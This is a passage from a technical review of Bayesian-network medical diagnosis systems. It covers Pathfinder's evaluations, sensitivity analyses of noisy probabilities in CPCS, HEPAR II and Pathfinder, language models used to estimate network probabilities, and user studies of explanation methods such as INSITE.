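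Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so Heckerman and Nathwani put the full network's advantage at about $6,000 per case. At their combined rate of $400 an hour, the extra 40 hours of work would pay for itself after three cases. The comparison of three methods gives Nathwani's value as only $10, which would roughly halve the benefit, but the network would still pay for itself quickly if the estimate of average loss is roughly correct. The calculation also assumes that pathologists would always accept the program's diagnosis.

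### Where the improvement came from

The ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in 15 cases. The full network did better in 12 of these, and Heckerman and Nathwani looked for the reason in each.

The arrows were meant to handle features that depend on each other, but Nguyen had reported such features in only three of the 12. In five others, the arrows had helped indirectly, by making the probabilities easier for Nathwani to estimate. For simple Bayes, he had to estimate how often each disease produces large lymphoid cells of a particular colour. For the full network, he first estimated which kinds of large cell the disease produces, and then the colour of each kind, so he no longer had to average over the kinds in his head.

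Partitions improved the probabilities in four cases. In two, Nathwani had simply learned more since building the earlier version. He had said that most diseases never produce small clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, a type of cell. During an earlier evaluation he saw such clusters in unexpected places, and he then spent a year watching for them. As with primary aldosteronism in QMR-DT, a probability of zero had gone uncorrected until real cases contradicted it.

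In another case, the full network did better because it split a disease in two. One form of necrotizing lymphadenitis always shows necrosis and sometimes has many plasma cells. The other form, Kikuchi's, may lack necrosis but never has many plasma cells. So a specimen with no necrosis and many plasma cells can't come from either form. Suppose the forms are equally common, 20% of Kikuchi's cases lack necrosis, and 40% of the others have many plasma cells. A program that treats them as one disease would store 10% for missing necrosis and 20% for many plasma cells. Simple Bayes would multiply these to get a 2% chance of both findings, when the true figure is zero. Checking the two stored numbers against real patients wouldn't reveal the error, because both numbers are correct.

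The full network did worse in three cases. Heckerman and Nathwani traced one to a missing set of probabilities. SimNet let an expert skip questions about situations he considered impossible, but did not remind him to go back if he later changed his mind. They forgot to go back several times, even though they had been watching for this mistake.

### One expert as source and yardstick

Nathwani supplied the network's probabilities and the values for the harm of each misdiagnosis. He also provided the test cases from his own referrals, set the reference standard and rated the results, so the test measured how well the program agreed with him.

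Heckerman and Nathwani considered using the true disease as the standard but had good reason not to. Experts often recognise a disease at a glance and then report mostly the features that support it, which makes any version of the program look good. Other pathologists miss or misread features, and no calculation can correct those errors. In a separate study that used the true diagnosis, errors in recognising features completely hid the difference between the two versions.

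Judging both versions against Nathwani's reading of the same list removes this problem, and it is a fair way to test whether one version represents his knowledge better than the other. But it probably favoured the newer version, because Nathwani's views had changed since he built the first one, and both were judged against his views at the time of the test.

The paper goes further and concludes that the full network is at least as accurate as its expert. The argument is that a loss of 16 micromorts is not significantly different from zero, which is Nathwani's loss by definition, and that the design could not reveal cases in which the program was right and he was wrong. That is true, but the design also could not reveal cases in which both were wrong. If Nathwani had a mistaken belief about a disease, he would have put it into the network and then marked the result as correct. The study is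 good evidence that about 85 hours of work captured one specialist's judgement, but it provides little evidence of how often he was right.

### Choosing and explaining the next observation

A Pathfinder user enters a few obvious features, sees the diseases ranked by probability, and can ask what to look for next. For each remaining feature, the program calculates how much observing it would improve the diagnosis on average, then subtracts the cost of observing it.

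Suppose a patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. Suppose also that missing Hodgkin's disease causes 500 units of harm and needless cancer treatment causes 100. Diagnosing mononucleosis has an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50, and diagnosing Hodgkin's disease has an expected loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90, so mononucleosis is the better choice.

Suppose a feature occurs in 80% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10% of those with mononucleosis. If it is present, the probability of Hodgkin's disease rises to 0.47, making it the better diagnosis, with an expected loss of 53. If it is absent, mononucleosis remains the better diagnosis, with an expected loss of 12. The feature will be present 17% of the time, so the expected loss after checking for it is 19. Checking therefore reduces the expected loss by 31 units, and the program would recommend it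 if it cost less than that.

This method considers one feature at a time, so it can overlook two features that are useful only together. Heckerman and colleagues cite an earlier heart disease program in which this limitation did little harm, and say that Nathwani was almost always impressed by Pathfinder's questions.

Pathfinder used a bar chart to explain why it recommended checking a particular feature next. In the published example, the leading diseases are the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles, and the program suggests looking for monocytoid cells. The bars show that finding these cells present or prominent would strongly favour AIDS, while their absence would slightly favour hyperplasia. A pathologist can read the chart quickly and compare it with a textbook. The chart doesn't explain how the features already entered produced the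 current probabilities.

Early users also found the program's reasoning confusing because it treated every disease separately, while they thought in terms of groups of similar diseases. The team added ways to group the diseases so that users could decide between broad categories first.

The team had Pathfinder recommend what to observe next, but left the final diagnosis to people who could ask the patient about their preferences. In the example, a patient with a 0.47 probability of Hodgkin's disease should choose treatment if they rate the harm of needless treatment at 100 units, but should wait if they dread it almost as much as a missed cancer and rate it above 444. The program's diagnoses changed in this way when the team altered the values. In an informal check, its recommendations about what to observe next hardly changed, even when the team replaced Nathwani's values with a crude rule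 that penalised only confusing a benign disease with a malignant one.

### Intellipath and the nineteen pathologists

In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder called Intellipath. It ran on ordinary personal computers and came with a videodisc of images, so that users unsure about a feature could see typical and unusual examples. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, and the team had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, skin and bone.

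A later study, *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology* (Nathwani and colleagues, 1997), tested 19 pathologists with and without Pathfinder on slides from 30 biopsies. It judged their diagnoses against those two experts had agreed on, rather than relying on Nathwani's opinion of a list of diagnoses. Ten pathologists used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides while nine worked without it, and the groups then swapped for the other 15.

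| | First 15 slides | Other 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| With Pathfinder | 35% correct | 44% correct |
| Without Pathfinder | 27% correct | 37% correct |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40% of the time with the program and 32% without it, a statistically significant difference. The group that began without Pathfinder improved from 27% to 44% when it got the program, but this exaggerates the program's effect. The other group did slightly better on the second set of slides even though it no longer had the program, so those slides may have been easier, or practice may have helped. Comparing the groups on the same slides gives an improvement of seven or eight percentage points.

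With Pathfinder, the pathologists were still wrong on 60% of slides. In the 53-case study, the full network had agreed with Nathwani 94% of the time when both worked from the same list of features. The two studies used different cases and different users, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one cause. But the 1997 study found that Pathfinder was much better than the pathologists at drawing conclusions from a given set of features, which suggests that many of the remaining mistakes came from misidentifying features on the slides. If a user reports follicles that aren't there, the program will calculate exact probabilities from a false finding.

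Pathfinder could catch some of these mistakes, because certain combinations of features don't fit any disease in its network. Pathologists reported such combinations significantly less often after using the program. But this check depends on Nathwani's zeros being correct. When he wrongly believed that a disease never produced epithelioid clusters, a pathologist who correctly reported them would have appeared to be mistaken.

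### Checking Pathfinder and checking QMR-DT

Pathfinder calculated its probabilities exactly from the network, so any error in its answer had to come from the numbers, the assumptions or the features entered, not from stopping the calculation too soon.

Because Pathfinder assumed one disease per specimen, a doctor could also check part of its answer by hand. The odds of early AIDS against florid follicular hyperplasia are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each reported feature, or for each group of features that depend on one another. The other 60 diseases don't affect the result. In QMR-DT, the comparison between two diseases could depend on every other disease that might explain the same findings, so a doctor could not isolate it.

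Nathwani's probabilities for Pathfinder were harder to check than QMR-DT's in one respect, because there were no published case counts to compare them with. A sceptic could instead ask another lymph node specialist. General pathologists, the program's intended users, could follow the arithmetic for two diseases, but few would have seen enough cases of either to dispute the probabilities.

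## The CPCS network and other tests of error in the probabilities

Nathwani spent about ten seconds on each of Pathfinder's probabilities, and QMR-DT's builders converted most of theirs from a five-point scale, so many of these numbers must be wrong. If errors of ordinary size mostly cancel out, an auditor can leave most of the numbers alone. Otherwise someone would have to check QMR-DT's 40,740 links one at a time. Researchers have used sensitivity analysis to study this question, changing a model's numbers or assumptions to see how much its answers change.

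### A network built from simulated patients

In the mid-1980s, R. Parker and Randolph Miller extended part of INTERNIST-1's knowledge base so that a computer could simulate patients with liver and bile diseases for medical students to manage. They called the program Computer-based Patient Case Simulation, or CPCS. It included the bodily states between a disease and its findings, states that INTERNIST-1's profiles mostly left out.

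*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013, first presented in 1994) describes how the QMR-DT project turned CPCS into a Bayesian network with several layers. A program generated the arrows from the stored knowledge, and the group corrected the result by hand. The network had 448 nodes and 908 arrows. Diseases and intermediate states could be absent, mild, moderate or severe, so the network could represent severity, which QMR-DT ignored. The group converted CPCS's frequencies into link probabilities, much as for QMR-DT, but had to assess over 560 other probabilities, mostly leaks.

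Noisy-OR handles only "present" and "absent", so the group used a generalization called noisy-MAX. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the patient shows the highest level. Suppose one disease alone leaves the liver at most mildly enlarged in 70% of patients, and another does so in 60%. Among patients with both diseases, 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, have a liver that is at most mildly enlarged, and the other 58% have one that is moderately or severely enlarged.

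Exact calculation on the whole network was impractical, so Henrion, Pradhan and others ran their tests of error on three subnetworks cut from a 365-node version. The subnetworks had two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 nodes, respectively. Cutting removed some causes of the remaining findings, and the group's software raised the leaks to compensate. For example, if a finding has a leak of 0.01 and the cut removes a disease with a prior of 0.02 and a link of 0.5, the leak becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.02.

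### Multiplying the odds by a thousand

*Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* reports the effects of adding random noise to the probabilities. The group took the base-10 logarithm of the odds, added a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, and converted the result back to a probability, because noise added directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. An error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by 10 to the power σ.

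| σ | Odds multiplied or divided by | A probability of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.86 or 0.72 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.98 or 0.29 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 or 0.04 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9998 or 0.004 |

The group tested σ values of 1, 2 and 3, which represent very large errors. For each of the three subnetworks and each σ value, they made ten copies with noise only in the links, ten with noise only in the leaks and ten with noise only in the priors. With the three originals, that made 273 networks.

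The full CPCS network generated the test patients, and the group revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from what a patient would volunteer to biopsy results. They ran 291,200 tests, which implies 3,200 partial or complete cases shared among the three subnetworks, from 640 patients at five stages each.

Without noise, the networks gave diseases that were present an average probability of 0.73. When a disease was absent, they gave its absence an average probability of 0.97. The paper plots the losses from noise and calls them modest. Noise in the links hurt performance the most overall, but the kinds of noise had different effects.

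| Noise in | When the disease is present | When the disease is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Significantly worse | No detectable change |
| Leaks | No detectable change at σ = 1 or 2 | Significantly worse |
| Priors | Slightly but significantly worse | Slightly but significantly worse |

At σ = 3, performance fell sharply with noise in the leaks or priors too.

Noise in the links makes networks miss diseases because overestimates and underestimates of a link don't cancel out, and on average they lower the odds of the disease. Take a finding with a link of 0.5 and a leak of 0.01. If the finding is present, it multiplies the odds of the disease by about 50. Raising the link's odds tenfold increases that factor to 91, but lowering them tenfold reduces it to 10, and the geometric mean of the two is 30. If the finding is absent, the same errors give a geometric mean of 0.29 instead of the correct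 factor of 0.5. Noise in the leaks tends to make present findings look more convincing than they are, which produces false alarms.

Leak noise had little effect in the CPCS test, but making the leaks equal badly damaged the rankings in the QMR-DT test. This may be because the QMR-DT test lowered most of the leaks, while the CPCS noise was as likely to raise a leak as to lower it.

*The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) added three more tests. Losses were only modest when frequencies were converted to probabilities in very different ways, and when patients had diseases outside the network. Reducing the four levels of severity to "present" and "absent" had no significant effect. These results are reassuring for QMR-DT, but the patients all came from CPCS itself, so the network's arrows were correct by construction, which isn't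 guaranteed for real patients.

### What the average leaves out

The CPCS tests scored a network by the average probability it gave to the truth, and this score can hide large errors. In an example from the 1996 paper on insensitivity, 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. Program A always gives the disease a probability of 0.7. Program B gives 1.0 to a random half of these patients and 0.4 to the rest. Both programs score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 (the paper prints 0.56, an addition error).

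The paper concludes that such noise doesn't matter on average, but it would matter to the patients. Three in ten of those to whom B gives a probability of 1.0 don't have the disease, and a doctor who relied on B and treated only at 0.5 or above would leave half the patients untreated for no reason. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, does distinguish the programs. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.30, where lower is better.

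*Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* also objects to using the average and recommends looking at the order of the most probable causes instead. In its preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults, some of the networks were more sensitive to imprecise probabilities than earlier work had suggested.

In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Agnieszka Onisko and Marek Druzdzel (2024) repeated the CPCS experiment on HEPAR II, a network for liver disease. They found that the average probability of the correct diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to raise the low priors of rare diseases. But in the individual patients they examined, the noise changed which diseases ranked first.

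### Pathfinder, tested twice

Keung-Chi Ng and Bruce Abramson instead counted correct diagnoses in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013, first presented in 1990). They used 60 classic cases with known diagnoses, and the original network ranked the right disease first in 59 of them. They made five noisy networks at each noise level by adding noise directly to every probability of a feature given a disease, then ran all 60 cases on each network.

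Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 cut the success rate from 98.3% to 90.0%. Ng and Abramson concluded that Nathwani's numbers were excellent and that his effort to refine them had been worthwhile.

The next year, in a follow-up study, Ng and Abramson (2013, first presented in 1991) called it a mistake to have varied the zeros and ones, which represent certainties. In their second test they left these unchanged and added noise to the log-odds of the other probabilities.

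| Standard deviation of the noise | First study, added to the probability | Follow-up, added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The columns use different units, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the zeros. In the first study, an error of 0.005 could turn a probability of 0.001 into 0.006, six times the correct value. In the follow-up, which used natural logarithms, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.28, even at the largest standard deviation in the table. That is a σ of about 0.11 on the CPCS scale, a small fraction of the noise in the CPCS tests.

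The first study found that diagnoses depending on one feature were the most vulnerable to errors in the probabilities. Pathfinder recognises hairy cell leukaemia entirely by its hairy cells, so an error in the probability for that feature can make it miss the disease. A disease with many relevant features can still be diagnosed correctly when the probability for any one of them is wrong.

The priors mattered more than in QMR-DT. With equal priors and no noise, Pathfinder got 53 of the 60 cases right instead of 59.

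### HEPAR II: overconfidence and rounding

HEPAR II has 70 nodes representing 11 liver diseases and 61 findings. Experts spent about 50 hours helping to draw its structure, but its 2,139 probabilities came from the records of 699 patients at a Warsaw clinic. Onisko and Druzdzel could therefore test it on real patients, which the CPCS group had not done. In the 2024 experiments, they held out one patient at a time, learned the probabilities from the others, added noise and diagnosed the held-out patient. They also tested seven smaller networks they had built from public medical datasets.

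In all eight networks, noise with a σ below about 0.2 had little effect on accuracy, and more noise reduced it. An expert's odds could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction with little loss of accuracy. In HEPAR II, noise in laboratory results and in the diseases' own probabilities reduced accuracy the most, although the differences were fairly small.

Experts' errors aren't purely random, because people tend to be overconfident. To simulate overconfidence, Onisko and Druzdzel lowered the smallest probability in each set and raised the largest by the same amount. They did the opposite to simulate underconfidence. Overconfidence did the least harm in every network, and underconfidence did the most.

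The design helps to explain this. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of patients with a disease. Multiplying the odds by ten, towards overconfidence, makes that 99%, and a positive result is still the more likely one. Dividing them by ten, towards underconfidence, makes it 47%, and a negative result becomes slightly more likely than a positive one. Counting correct diagnoses can also miss overconfidence. A network that gives 0.99 when it should give 0.7 still gets full marks if its first choice is right, but it would mislead a doctor who reads the probability as well as the ranking.

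Rounding turned out to be harmless except when it created zeros. In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded HEPAR II's probabilities to coarser and coarser scales, then repeated the test after replacing each zero created by rounding with a tiny probability, such as 0.001.

| Probabilities rounded to | Correct, with the new zeros | Correct, with the zeros replaced |
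|---|---|---|
| Nearest 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Nearest 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Nearest 0.2 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to the nearest tenth halved the accuracy, and nearly all of that loss came from small probabilities being rounded to 0. Replacing those zeros with 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01 made little difference to which value worked best. This is good evidence for the five-point scale behind QMR-DT, which is coarse but never gives a link a probability of 0 or 1.

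### Five errors in one diagnosis

A small example shows why some errors cancel and others don't. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and correct numbers would make A three times as probable as B. The patient lacks five findings that only A can cause, each with a true link of 0.70. The patient also has a finding that either disease can cause, with a link of 0.3 from each and a leak of 0.001.

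Suppose the expert enters each of the five links as either 0.80 or 0.55, at random. Each absent finding then counts against A too much or too little by a factor of 1.5. In 20 of the 32 possible patterns, all but one of the errors cancel. If the expert enters 0.80 for all five, no errors cancel, and the odds of A are too low by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A single mistake in converting INTERNIST-1's frequencies to probabilities would have this effect.

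| Error | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.75 |
| Five random errors, commonest results | 2 or 4.5 | 0.67 or 0.82 |
| The same error in all five links | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| A's link to the shared finding entered as 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| That link missing altogether | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A zero probability of the shared finding in A | 0 | 0 |

The missing link causes a much larger error than the link that is three times too weak, because if the patient has A, only the tiny leak can then account for the finding. The false zero is worse still, because two further findings that each favoured A by 20 to 1 would bring the probability of A back to 0.80 after the missing link but would leave it at zero after the false zero, as with primary aldosteronism in QMR-DT.

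*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (Onisko and Druzdzel, 2024) also found that missing arrows harmed performance. It tested eight networks learned from medical data, and most tolerated the loss of about 10% of their nodes or 20% of their arrows. Losing the most informative nodes did more harm. In a network for interpreting fetal heart recordings, removing the most informative 20% of nodes reduced the score for recognising normal recordings from 0.94 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the most informative 40% reduced it to 0.64.

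Onisko and Druzdzel found that reversing even most of the arrows did surprisingly little harm. But they relearned the probabilities from the data after each change, so the probabilities could adjust to the faulty structure. QMR-DT had no such data, and its reversed arrow from heart attack to smoking kept its number from the old profile. These tests therefore probably understate the harm that structural errors do in hand-built networks.

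### Asking a language model for the numbers

Language models can now supply probabilities much faster than an expert. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to estimate the probabilities in 80 published networks, from medicine to finance. The models received each network's arrows and a description of its nodes. The best method was usually to ask for the probability of each possible value separately and then scale the answers to add up to 1.

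The researchers measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With this method, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models that answer without extended reasoning came closer to the published numbers than a uniform guess did. This is a low bar, since an answer of 0.4 beats the uniform guess of 0.5 when the published probability is 0.2. GPT-4o did best on the medical networks. Two models built for extended reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

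Using the probability that a language model assigned to the word "True", instead of asking the model for a number, was worse than choosing numbers at random. A 2025 study of diagnosis, *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, has the subtitle "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

The estimates were more useful when combined with data. Nafar and colleagues treated a model's answer as if it came from a set number of imaginary patients, then added the counts from real ones. If an answer of 0.2 counts as ten patients, and two of three real patients have the finding, the new estimate is (2 + 2) / 13, or 0.31. Across the 80 networks, GPT-4o's answers combined with three samples came closer to the published numbers than 30 samples alone.

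They also tested the numbers on nine classification tasks, not all of them medical, and scored the results using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Source of the numbers, in simple Bayes networks | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing, for comparison | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.61 |
| Ten records alone | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o and ten records | 0.72 |
| All the training records | 0.70 |

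Ten real records were thus more useful than GPT-4o's estimates alone. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the study and may well do better. But the 80 networks were public, and Nafar and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen the answers in training. They say that beating a uniform guess doesn't qualify a model for use in health care.

Some newer work tests probabilities without using real patients. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic program that keeps its probability calculations separate from a language model. Some of its knowledge bases nevertheless take their probabilities entirely from language models. No real patients were available for testing these, so a language model also supplied the probabilities used to generate test patients. A good score would mainly show that the program agreed with a language model's estimates about disease, much as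 Pathfinder's 53-case study measured agreement with Nathwani.

Getting every probability from one model also makes shared errors more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, tended to be overconfident, and did best on networks with extreme probabilities and worst on those with moderate ones. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this bias, but comparing a sample of its answers with patient counts could.

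Language models can also help to draw a network's arrows. In *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (Cypko, Salim and colleagues, 2025), four clinicians each used a language model to build, within an hour, a network for staging cancer of the larynx. The more experienced clinicians built larger networks but occasionally reversed cause and effect. Four participants are too few to show reliably how common such errors are, but careful work on the probabilities can't repair them.

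### What to check first

An auditor of a hand-built network should check the arrows first, looking especially for missing ones between diseases that often occur together and between a disease and its well-known findings. The auditor should check the zero probabilities next. A computer can list them in seconds, and a specialist only has to say whether each combination is truly impossible. Pathfinder's false zeros for epithelioid clusters would have been on such a list, but Nathwani believed they were correct at the time, so someone else would have had to review it.

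The few numbers that determine many others come next. In QMR-DT, these are the five conversions from frequency to probability and the line that converts imports to leak probabilities. A clinic with patient records could check the five conversions against a few dozen well-documented links.

Individual probabilities near 0 or 1 deserve attention before those in the middle. An error of 0.035 in a link probability at the top of QMR-DT's scale could make an absent finding count more than three times too heavily, while the same error at 0.50 changes the weight by less than 8%. The probabilities for laboratory results and for features that decide a diagnosis by themselves, such as hairy cells, also deserve attention before those for ordinary symptoms.

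This order applies to the network as a whole, and a particular patient's diagnosis may still depend on an ordinary link. According to Onisko and Druzdzel, Linda van der Gaag and Silja Renooij showed that typical networks contain numbers for which a small change greatly alters an answer. They proposed calculating how much each number can change before the order of the most probable diagnoses changes. In the example above, A's link to the shared finding could fall from 0.3 to about 0.1 before B became more probable than A. A doctor may be unsure whether the true figure is 0.3 or 0.2 but quite sure that it is above 0.1.

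## Explanations of a network's answer, tested on users

A specialist could approve every arrow and number in a network and still not see why it gave a particular patient a 0.49 probability of having a disease. Most methods of explaining an answer measure how much each of the patient's findings changed it. *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems* is an early proposal of this kind. But there are several reasonable ways to measure the change, and they can disagree completely.

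### Dividing the credit between two facts

The simplest measure is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio. In the network with diseases A and B, 50.5% of patients with A have the finding, as do 1.08% of those without A, so the ratio is about 47. Ten times its natural logarithm is about 38, so the finding is worth 38 points on the scale used earlier to compare QMR-DT with INTERNIST-1. The prior probability of A, 0.02, is worth −39 points. The sum is just below zero, so the probability of A given the finding is 0.49.

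A doctor can add up a list of weights by hand, and this works well when findings are independent and no other disease could also explain them. But if a test has also confirmed B, the probability of A falls back to about 0.02. The table gives four ways to divide that result into contributions from the finding and from B.

| Method | Weight of the finding | Weight of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the finding, then B | +38 | −37 | +1 |
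| Enter B, then the finding | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Consider each fact alone | +38 | 0 | +38 |
| Remove each fact in turn from the full set | +1 | −37 | −36 |

Both orders of entry give the correct total of +1, but one makes it look as if B cancelled strong evidence for A, and the other as if neither fact mattered much. Considering each fact alone would leave A at 0.49, and adding up the effects of removing them would put it below 0.001. Every weight in the table is correct, but no row shows the doctor that B already accounts for the finding.

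Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, also show that removing findings one at a time can miss some that matter. They use logical examples, but the two bilirubin tests for alcoholic hepatitis would show the same problem in a network that represented them as always agreeing. Removing either test result would change nothing because the other would provide the same information. The explanation would therefore leave out both, even if together they had decided the diagnosis.

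### How INSITE takes an answer apart

The main early program for explaining Bayesian networks was INSITE, which Jaap Suermondt described in his 1992 doctoral thesis at Stanford. It works on any network, in roughly four steps:

1. Remove a finding, recalculate the disease's probability, and measure the difference.
2. Ignore differences too small to matter. The user sets the limit by giving a range within which a change in the probability would make no difference to them.
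3. Separate the findings that support the overall change from those that conflict with it, by checking which way the probability moves when each one is removed.
4. List the chains of arrows from each important finding to the disease. Discard any chain containing a variable whose probability hardly changed, then cut arrows in the remaining chains to see which of them matter.

In the earlier example with two findings, A had a probability of 0.96. Removing the first finding lowers it to 0.45 and removing the second lowers it to 0.49, so INSITE would list both as support for A.

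Each removal requires a new calculation. To catch cases like the bilirubin tests, the program must also remove findings in groups, and the number of groups doubles with each added finding. Nine findings form 511 possible groups, and the 38 findings of a typical QMR-DT teaching case form about 275 billion.

### Following the paths

INSITE's chains are useful when a finding affects the probability of a disease in more than one way. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an invented skin condition and sunscreen. People who used the sunscreen had probably been to a particular beach, which raises the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The sunscreen itself lowers it by 4. A single figure of +28 would hide the sunscreen's protective effect.

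Nyberg and colleagues treat competing causes in a similar way. Their explanation gives a finding's effect without the other fact, then what the other fact changes, and then the effect that remains. For disease A, this would read: "On its own, the finding raises the probability of A from 0.02 to 0.49. B also accounts for the finding. With B confirmed, the finding hardly raises the probability of A." The table lacks this explanation, but 38 findings form 703 pairs, and Nyberg and colleagues say their method suits only small networks.

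A program can choose automatically which paths to describe together. The method in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of two paths combined with the product of their separate effects. If a light comes on only when two coins both land heads, learning that one coin landed heads triples the odds that the light is on. Tripling the odds twice gives a probability of 0.75, but with two heads the light is certainly on, so the program has to present the two facts as one argument. It then puts each argument into words, for example that an abnormal X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely.

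Verbal arguments can also come with misleading numbers. In *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, Butz (2024) turns a network into rules and measures an argument's strength by multiplying the strengths of its rules. In a small example about diabetes, the odds against the disease are 9 to 1 before any tests. An argument from no insulin treatment to normal blood sugar to no diabetes has a strength of 494.7, although nobody has measured the patient's blood sugar. Butz warns that the strength is not the odds of the conclusion, but a doctor who saw only the number could easily mistake it for those odds.

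Tracing paths would add little to explanations of QMR-DT's answers, because the only indirect routes in that network alternate between competing diseases and other findings. CPCS also has intermediate states, so a path-tracing program would have more to describe.

### Thirteen anaesthesia trainees

Suermondt and Cooper (2022, first presented in 1992), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested INSITE with ALARM, a 37-node network for interpreting the monitors used during surgery. Six residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases. For each case, they made an assessment from a short history and nine monitor readings, then consulted ALARM and assessed the case again. Each participant had INSITE's explanations for half the cases and only ALARM's probabilities for the other half, which gave 65 assessments of each kind.

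| Result after consulting ALARM | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong share of the list grew | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong share of the list shrank | 13 | 16 |
| Confidence rose, judging by planned actions | 19 | 31 |
| Confidence fell | 10 | 4 |
| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |
| Rated ALARM's model worse than "captures essence" | 14 | 24 |

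The explanations mostly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses. Suermondt and Cooper report p-values of 0.01 for the increase in the share of diagnoses that were wrong and 0.03 for new wrong diagnoses, which match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give 0.03 and 0.06. Both kinds of test treat the 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people. Participants didn't rate ALARM's advice as more helpful with explanations.

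A more serious limitation is that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases, because the researchers chose cases where it did so to avoid misleading anyone. Participants could therefore become more accurate simply by agreeing with the computer. The rise in confidence is reassuring only if the same explanations wouldn't also have made people confident in a wrong answer. Suermondt and Cooper raise this question but leave it for a later study.

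The last row is the most interesting for an auditor. With explanations, participants more often found ALARM's model too simple, perhaps because they could see how many possibilities it left out. The paper calls this result significant at a p-value of 0.10, but most researchers would not.

Suermondt and Cooper don't report how long participants took. They say that generating explanations greatly increased computation, and they wondered whether clinicians would think the result worth a delay or a charge.

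### Explanations for the emergency department

Kyrimi and colleagues simplified INSITE for doctors with little time. Their program never removes findings in groups, and it sets the limit itself, lowering it until at least half the findings are on the list. They tried it on a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in badly injured patients.

The explanation has three levels. For a patient with an 11% probability of coagulopathy, the first level listed facts that raised the risk, including fluids given before hospital, a low consciousness score and blood in the chest, and facts that lowered it, including the absence of a long-bone fracture. The second level described unobserved states, such as the supply of oxygen to the tissues, and the third showed how each finding affected those states.

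Sixteen clinicians assessed ten cases, first alone and then with the network's prediction, which came with an explanation in half the cases. The explanation had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the prediction (p = 0.82). Their planned next steps stayed the same throughout. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest that the first steps in treating such patients are fairly standard, and that very experienced clinicians needed little help.

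Clinicians rated coagulopathy more likely in patients who had it when they saw an explanation (p = 0.048). The researchers also tested whether explanations lowered the ratings for patients without it (p = 0.98). If that test was one-sided, as its wording suggests, the ratings probably tended to rise for these patients too. The explanations may then have made clinicians more worried about coagulopathy in general without helping them tell the two groups apart. One participant commented that the weighting leaned towards coagulopathy.

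Kyrimi and colleagues also report that 71% of the clinicians' answers were similar to the explanations, meaning that the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician had named. This is weak evidence that the network reasons as clinicians do, because the program lists at least half of all the findings by design. If a clinician names four findings, a random half of all the findings would include at least two of them about 69% of the time.

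### Liking an explanation and predicting the network

Several newer studies mainly measure opinions. Sevilla and colleagues asked 25 people from computing and engineering to compare explanations of a small network for lung disease, and analysed the answers of 21. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the probability had changed, but their understanding was not tested. The verbal arguments scored 4.1 out of 5, a plain statement of the change 3.24, and the first level of Kyrimi's explanation 3.15.

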